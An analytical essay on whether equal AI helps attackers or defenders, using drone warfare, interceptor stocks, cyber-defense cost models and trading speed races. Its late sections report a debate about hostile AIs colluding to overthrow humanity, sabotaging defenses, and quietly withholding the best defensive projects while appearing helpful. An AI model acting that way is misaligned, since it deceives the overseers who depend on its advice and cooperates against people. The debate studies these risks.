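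Ukraine answered with large numbers of cheap interceptor drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May 2026, and that Russia then launched noticeably fewer. But Russia was preparing jet-powered drones, which leave defenders less time to react. It launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that Russian factories were soon making about 3,000 a month, according to *Russia builds 3,000 jet drones monthly to counter Ukrainian interceptors, HUR says* (Euromaidan Press).

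The table shows the share that Ukraine says it stopped. The October figures are from the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*, and the late November figures are from Vivdych (2026), *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*.

| 2026 | Jet-powered drones stopped | Other drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| September | 55% | – |
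| October | 66% | 89% |
| Last week of November | 77% | 91% |

Ukraine stopped 75% of all the Shahed-type drones launched in October, which implies that about three fifths of them had jet engines.

Neither side's lead lasted more than a few months, as the old-balance view would predict. But Russia needed a faster engine to regain its lead, because a smarter drone with the old propeller would still have been slow. Ukraine's interception rate has since recovered, but its cost-exchange ratio may not have. Stopping one jet drone costs between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the weapon (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*). Ukraine could keep up a 77% interception rate for years with cheap interceptors, but not with Patriots.

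### When money can't buy more

In the first 39 days of the 2026 war with Iran, the United States used between 1,060 and 1,430 of its 2,330 newest Patriot interceptors, or roughly 27 to 37 a day. Lockheed Martin makes about 650 a year, fewer than two a day, and half of those go to other countries. It plans to reach 2,000 a year by 2030, or five to six a day.

By July, the US had fewer than 1,000 Patriot interceptors, according to Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*. That month, the US Army awarded Lockheed Martin a contract worth up to $58.6 billion for more of them through fiscal 2032 (Army Times, 2026). But Park writes in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* that "the problem today isn't money; it's time". Even if Congress approves the 3,203 Patriots in the 2027 budget request, the first will not arrive until May 2029.

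A shortage of American interceptors may already have weakened Ukraine's defence against ballistic missiles. In April 2026 Ukraine stopped 89% of Russian drones but only 17% of ballistic missiles, compared with an average of 37% of ballistic missiles in the first three months of the year. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, suggests that the shortage contributed to the drop. Russia fired only 48 ballistic missiles that month, so the drop could partly be chance.

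Attackers have limited stocks too. In the opening four days of the war, Iran launched over 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles, but after a week it was launching 83% fewer drones and 90% fewer missiles. But an attacker can save up weapons for a year and fire them in one night at a place it chooses, while a defender with the same factories has to spread its interceptors over every place the attacker might hit.

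### Which costs AI lowers

AI can reduce the cost of guiding weapons, planning attacks and operating drones, but it does much less to reduce the cost of motors, explosives and factories. Guidance may account for little of a weapon's price. A 1,000-pound American bomb with a guidance kit costs less than $100,000, while a JASSM cruise missile that delivers the same weight with similar accuracy costs $2.6 million. The extra money mainly buys range, because a plane has to fly close to the target to drop the bomb. Even if AI made guidance free, it would save at most the $66,000 cost of the kit.

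The United States can now strike distant targets more cheaply with LUCAS, its $35,000 copy of the Shahed drone, which flies about 500 miles. But LUCAS carries only 40 pounds of explosives, so each pound delivered costs $875, which is less than the cruise missile's $2,600 but much more than the bomb's $100.

Superintelligent AI might also design cheaper motors and run factories with fewer people. Somebody would still have to build those factories and supply them with metal and chemicals, so these savings would probably come later than savings in guidance.

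Cheap guidance should help defenders more when the attacking drones are slow. A drone needs little intelligence to find a power station, which doesn't move, while an interceptor has to hit a small object in flight. In the spring of 2026, Russia launched about four waves a month of more than 500 drones each. If every interceptor needs its own pilot, Ukraine must have hundreds of pilots ready on one night, but an AI could steer hundreds of interceptors at once.

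Better guidance helps attackers when the defense works by confusing a drone. Jamming a drone's signals is one of the cheapest defenses, but the jet-powered Geran-4 can keep tracking its target after it loses contact with its operator, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. Defenders then have to rely on more expensive defenses. Ballistic missiles travel several kilometers a second, so an interceptor needs a powerful motor to stop one, however good its guidance is.

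### Computing as the scarce input

AI also needs physical inputs such as chips and electricity. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, argues that the cost of computing could hurt defenders. Older security software costs almost nothing to run, so a company can use it everywhere. The most capable AI performs better the longer it runs, so the cost of using it grows with the number of things to protect. A defender may be unable to afford the best AI for everything it has to protect, while an attacker can afford to concentrate it on one part.

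Suppose a program has 1,000 parts, and 50 of them contain one serious flaw each. Searching a part costs $10,000. Both sides use the same AI, which finds any flaw in the parts it searches. The defender repairs every flaw the AI finds. The attacker doesn't know which parts the defender has searched, so he searches parts at random until he finds a flaw.

| Parts the defender searches | Defender's cost | Flaws left, on average | Attacker's average cost to find one |
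|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 50 | about $200,000 |
| 100 | $1 million | 45 | about $220,000 |
| 500 | $5 million | 25 | about $390,000 |
| 900 | $9 million | 5 | about $1.7 million |
| 1,000 | $10 million | 0 | he can't find one |

The defender's first $1 million raises the attacker's cost by only about $20,000, while the last $1 million leaves the attacker no flaws to find. A hospital that can afford to search only a tenth of its software therefore gets very little protection for its money. Withers also thinks that complex software, as people write it now, has a practically inexhaustible supply of flaws. If so, defenders would never find them all.

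Falling prices help the defender in this example. Withers notes that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. After one such fall, the defender could search all 1,000 parts for $1 million. But the newest models remain expensive, and an attacker who uses one on a few parts may find flaws that last year's model missed.

The best reply to Withers's argument is that defenders can share the work. Withers makes part of this reply himself when he says that widely available tools can find and fix flaws for many defenders at once. If 50,000 organizations use the program, they can split the cost of searching all of it and pay $200 each. One repair then protects everyone who installs it. Attackers often have to work in secret, so each may have to pay for a separate search.

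Sharing the cost of defense has limits. A flaw in a program with 50,000 users is also worth more to an attacker, who may spend more to find it. Each user would prefer that the others pay, so the maker or a government may have to. A shared repair also doesn't fix weaknesses in a hospital's own passwords, settings and forgotten machines, which no other defender has a reason to search. Withers's argument is therefore strongest for systems that only one organization uses, and weakest for widely used software like Firefox.

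### A race that nobody can stop running

If AI makes both attackers and defenders faster, both may spend more without either gaining an advantage. High-frequency traders, who use computers to trade within fractions of a second, have already competed on speed in this way. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) describes a study by the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim of a fund and a futures contract that both follow the S&P 500 index of American shares. When the price of one moves, a fast trader can profit by trading the other before its price catches up.

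In 2005 these trading opportunities typically lasted 97 milliseconds. By 2011 they lasted seven but were just as profitable, so greater speed had only changed who could collect the money. Firms paid for faster connections, including a $300 million cable that cut communication time between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13. Within a few years, microwave towers had made the cable look obsolete.

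The race also has attackers and a defender. Suppose a firm has offered to sell a share at $10, and then news makes the share worth more. The firm tries to cancel its offer while nine others try to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so if all ten firms are equally fast, the seller has only a one in ten chance of cancelling in time. That chance stays the same if they all become a thousand times faster.

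Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured these races using nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. The messages included failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel, which ordinary market data leave out. A typical share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, and the winner most often beat the next firm by five to ten millionths of a second. The average race was worth about £2, but the total across the world's stock markets was about $5 billion a year. Eliminating the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%, on one standard measure.

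No firm can safely drop out. Suppose two equally fast firms split a prize of $10 million a year, and either can spend $4 million to become faster. If only one spends, it wins the whole prize and keeps $6 million. If both spend, they split the prize and each keeps $1 million, instead of the $5 million it would keep if neither spent. Each firm still does better by spending, whatever the other does.

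So when the prize goes to whoever is first and extra speed doesn't shrink it, equally matched racers gain no advantage over each other but still spend the money. To change this, Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges collect orders and process them together, for example every 100 milliseconds, so that being a millionth of a second ahead would rarely matter. Nobody can impose such a rule on both an attacker and a defender, as an exchange can on all its traders. But a hospital can slow down activity on its own network, for example by requiring a wait before anyone can delete files.

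Fast thinking helps the defender more when the attack itself can't be sped up. Once an engineered disease is released, its makers can't make it spread faster by thinking faster, but the defender's AI might design a vaccine in a day instead of months. The defender would still need factories to make the doses and people to deliver them.

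## Whether both sides can use equal AI equally

Two sides can have the same AI and get very different amounts of use from it. If an AI designs a vaccine in a day, people still have to test it, approve it and agree to take it, whereas whoever released the disease didn't need anyone's permission.

### Attackers can let AI make mistakes

Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. He starts from a saying by the computer security researcher Halvar Flake that offense's problems are all technical and defense's are all political. An attacker wants to know whether his exploit works and how to avoid detection. Martin reports that Chismon thinks automated tools suit this work because success is obvious: the exploit works, or the malware contacts its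 owner.

Defenders seldom get such a clear sign. If a hospital detects no break-ins for a year, its defenses may be good, nobody may have attacked it, or an intruder may already be inside. An AI that learns by trial and error can't learn much from such an ambiguous result.

The defender's AI also has to work on systems that people are using. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a bad patch can cut off a company's remote staff, and a bad firewall rule can stop part of its business. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. He says some company directors would see little difference between an attack that takes down their computers and a botched defense that does the same, except that they can complain only to the defenders.

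Suppose a hospital and an intruder use the same AI, which gets 99 of every 100 actions right. The occasional error hardly affects the intruder. The hospital lets the AI make 2,000 changes a year to its live systems, so 20 are wrong. If one in ten of those stops something that patients need, the hospital has two serious outages a year. It could have a person check every change, but at 15 minutes each that would take 500 hours a year, and intruders could attack while changes waited for review.

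This part of the problem should shrink as AI improves. If the AI made only one mistake in 10,000 changes, the hospital would have a serious outage about once in 50 years. But the hospital would need evidence that the AI is that reliable. To be 95% confident, it would have to see about 30,000 changes in a row without a mistake, which would take 15 years at 2,000 a year.

Better AI does less to solve the political problems. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) lists some of Chismon's examples: getting money to replace an old server, finding a time to install patches, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody knows what it might break. Heaton points out that a director could settle some of these in an afternoon, but no security product can. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) gives the example of an airport computer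 that still runs Windows XP because nobody has updated the other software on it. A superintelligent AI could write an excellent request for a new computer, but the airport might still spend the money on something else.

### Law and consent

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes a "fundamental asymmetry" in which defensive AI has to obey the law but hostile AI can break it. The 2017 WannaCry attack shows how much this can matter even without AI. WannaCry was a worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself, and it encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) estimates that it reached between 3 million and 16 million computers, although it encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand.

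Two months before the WannaCry worm spread, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that the worm exploited. Somebody could have used the same flaw to spread a second worm that installed the patch. But that person would have been breaking into millions of computers without their owners' permission, and the patch might have stopped some of them from working. WannaCry's makers didn't have to worry about either problem.

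Defenders also need other people's consent outside computing. Air filters protect only the buildings whose owners install them, and a vaccine works best when most people agree to take it. A government could override some refusals, but Vitalik Buterin warns that a powerful AI could take over a centralized defense and use it to attack. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves." Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario that Buterin was criticizing, replied that people sometimes have no choice but to hunt the wolves. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because it isn't practical for everyone to wear body armor.

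The law also restrains attackers, though equal AI could weaken this effect. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that the risk of arrest has prevented some attacks. Investigators often identify a group by the malware it reuses or the hours it works. An AI can write new malware for each attack and work around the clock, so it leaves fewer such clues. Investigators will have better tools too, but the paper predicts that attackers will gain at first.

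### Organizations that are slow to act

Many organizations don't use the defenses they already have. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a 2025 British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed.

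These businesses may have acted sensibly. There have always been far more vulnerable companies than skilled attackers, so a small company could reasonably expect to be left alone. AI removes much of that protection by letting one person attack many more targets and letting people with little training carry out attacks. The paper also warns that slow organizations can't catch up by copying today's best defenders, because attackers will be faster by the time they do.

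A company can respond to a warning and still be breached, as the credit reporting company Equifax was in 2017. In March, it learned of a serious flaw in software it used, and staff began installing the patch immediately, but they missed one application in an old part of the network. Attackers got in that May, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. By then the attackers had stolen records on about 148 million Americans.

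A good AI with access to the whole network could probably have found the forgotten application in minutes. But auditors had told Equifax years earlier to make an accurate inventory of its systems and install patches automatically, and it had done neither. The defender's AI may have to report what it finds to someone who doesn't read the report, while the attackers' AI can act on what it finds.

### Why the gap might close

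Most of these obstacles are customs that people can change. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarize threat information for human analysts. His agency suggests judging riskier uses by how many systems an action could affect, how much harm it could do, how critical those systems are, how predictable the result is and whether the action is reversible.

Defenders can also make decisions before an attack. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* argues that the most important policy question is who has the authority to decide. Older automation carries out a response that people have already approved, while newer AI chooses among several permitted responses. A hospital could let its AI disconnect a receptionist's laptop for ten minutes without waiting for approval, but never a drug pump. Someone would still be accountable for that rule.

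Britain is trying to do this on a national scale. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the NCSC wants AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. SecurityWeek describes a plan for "red" agents that play the attacker and "blue" agents that defend. This would give defenders some of the clear feedback Chismon says they lack. If a red agent got into a system yesterday and can't today, the defense has probably improved, although the hospital still has to check that its own doctors can get in.

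Some defenses don't need AI at all. MalwareTech tells defenders to "stop trying to fight AI with AI," and its examples include automated attacks that long predate today's AI. WannaCry spread without anyone guiding it, but it couldn't get into a patched computer through the flaw it exploited. The NCSC found that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it saw in autumn 2026, which supports this view. That finding is less reassuring about an attacker who can study those practices and find a way around them.

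Attackers also have trouble using AI. Someone who buys access from an illegal reseller can't be sure which model he is getting, whether anyone is recording what he does, or when the AI company will cut him off. He can't test a plan on the real hospital without the risk of alerting it. Even without AI, attackers often misjudge what their tools will do. WannaCry caused more than $4 billion in losses but earned its makers only about $250,000, partly because a security researcher triggered the program's shutdown switch. After a 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages in the United States, the alleged attackers said they hadn't meant to do so much damage.

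These problems matter to criminals who want money and to governments that want to avoid a war, but less to someone who wants as much destruction as possible. A hostile AI that runs on its own computers wouldn't have to trust a reseller either.

### What defenders gain from numbers

Defenders outnumber attackers and can cooperate in public. Tunguz quotes Jonathan Jaffe, head of security at the insurer Lemonade, as pointing out that a company's suppliers can all use AI to improve their products at the same time. Hospitals could also pool their evidence about whether an AI is reliable. If 100 similar hospitals shared their records, they would reach the 30,000 changes in about eight weeks instead of 15 years.

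Defenders could also share warnings. Suppose an attacker uses the same method on 1,000 hospitals, ten a day, and each has a 20% chance of noticing. The chance that at least one notices on the first day is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. If it warns the others and they block the method overnight, the attacker usually gets no further than the first ten. If the hospitals don't share warnings, the attacker can work through all 1,000 in 100 days.

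A faster attacker could hit all 1,000 hospitals on the first day, before a warning could help, or use a different method on each. Sharing warnings is also hard. In ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, the security executive Pete Luban says the biggest challenge will be getting government and industry to share information in a form that others can trust and use. A hospital may not want to announce that someone has broken in, and a false warning could make all of them block something they need.

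### The cost of being late

Even a defender who solves all these problems may solve them late. Suppose both sides can get the same AI, whose strength doubles every six months. The attacker uses each new model immediately, while the defender takes six months to test and install it. When the attacker's AI has a strength of 8, the defender's has a strength of 4. Six months later, they have strengths of 16 and 8. The defender's AI improves at the same rate as the attacker's but is always half as strong.

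If the defender is L months late and capability doubles every T months, the attacker's advantage is 2^(L/T).

| Defender's delay | Doubles every 12 months | Doubles every 6 months | Doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 24 months | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |

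In a contest that works like a lottery, where each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, an attacker twice as strong as the defender wins two times in three. Real capability may not predict wins this exactly, but the table shows why a delay that was tolerable when technology changed slowly could become dangerous.

The delay could also favor the defender. Mozilla had Mythos Preview before the public did. If a software maker uses the original model immediately and attackers must wait six months for an equally good open model, the maker has twice their strength. A hospital that takes a year to install the same model has half their strength. Parity therefore depends on the defender, even if everyone eventually uses the same AI.

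Britain's plan may be slow by this measure. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that the government wants its new defenses operating within five years. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* reports that the length of cyber task AI can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every five months. If that continued for five years, the length would double 12 times, growing about 4,000-fold. The trend may not last, and parts of the system could start working sooner, but a defense designed for today's attackers could be out of date before it is finished.

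The example also illustrates Buterin's point that accelerating growth widens a small lead. If capability keeps doubling every six months, a defender who is six months behind always has half the attacker's strength. If the doubling time falls to three months, the same delay leaves her with a quarter. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that the worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by 100. Whoever made the discovery could use it to find the next improvements before anyone else.

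### Whether there would be a good AI to defend with

Buterin's case for defense assumes that the second-strongest AI is nearly as capable as the strongest and is on people's side. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a friendly superintelligent AI could prepare quickly enough for any particular attack, such as an engineered disease, but he doubted that one would exist. In the bad ending of AI 2027, nobody learns how to make AI loyal to people, and he imagines the leading companies merging with their rivals or driving them out of business. The most capable AIs then all work together toward goals that people don't share.

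Kokotajlo also expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months. He fears that friendly AIs six months behind a hostile one would lose, because the hostile AI might sabotage their defenses or think of a strategy they had missed. The researcher Tom Davidson replied that a six-month lag seems fine, since building large-scale physical infrastructure takes years. Each could be right about a different kind of attack. A defender who starts six months late still has 18 months if the hostile AI needs two years to build a robot army, but has no time to catch up if it can shut down the power grid in an afternoon.

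The defenses might also come from hostile AIs. The alignment researcher Abram Demski pointed out that if the best AIs were all allied against people, they could fail to develop an important defense or build a poor version of it. Davidson suggested that a company could check for this by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and having human experts make their own list. If the AI left out an excellent idea, that would be some evidence that it was holding back. Kokotajlo thought the AI could get away with it by putting money into many impressive projects, but not the ones that would stop it. Some employees might suspect the truth, but he doubted that they could convince the rest.

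Having several rival AIs might not help either. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, expects that if all of them were hostile, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide what they gained. Davidson asked why they wouldn't make deals with people instead. One AI that changed sides could expose the others, and people can offer contracts backed by courts, while AIs planning to break the law have less reason to trust one another. Finnveden favored trying to make such deals. But even if a large enough offer would prevent a takeover, he thought it less than 50% likely that people would make one. He also thought that beyond some level of AI capability, people probably couldn't tell which AI was telling the truth.

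### Two different disagreements

Much of Kokotajlo's disagreement with Buterin is about whether attackers and defenders would have equal AI, not what would happen if they did. He also told another commenter that he thinks offense generally beats defense in AI, so he might still expect the attacker to win when both sides have equal AI. But his argument about mergers and untrustworthy AI doesn't support that view, because it describes defenders without equal AI. In Chismon's argument, defenders can have the same models as attackers but can't use them as freely.

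People who argue about whether "good AI will stop bad AI" often mix these questions together, although different evidence bears on each. We can use records of how far rival companies trail the leader to judge whether parity is likely, but not who would win under parity. Matches between two copies of the same model are meant to test that, but they don't test whether a hospital would let its copy act.

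The distinction also affects what people should do. If the main danger is that one side gets far ahead, spreading capable AI more widely makes everyone safer, as Buterin argues. If attackers win even when both sides are equal, spreading AI gives more people the means to attack successfully. If defenders lose mainly because they can't use what they have, a hospital will gain less from a better model than from a director who decides in advance what the model may do.
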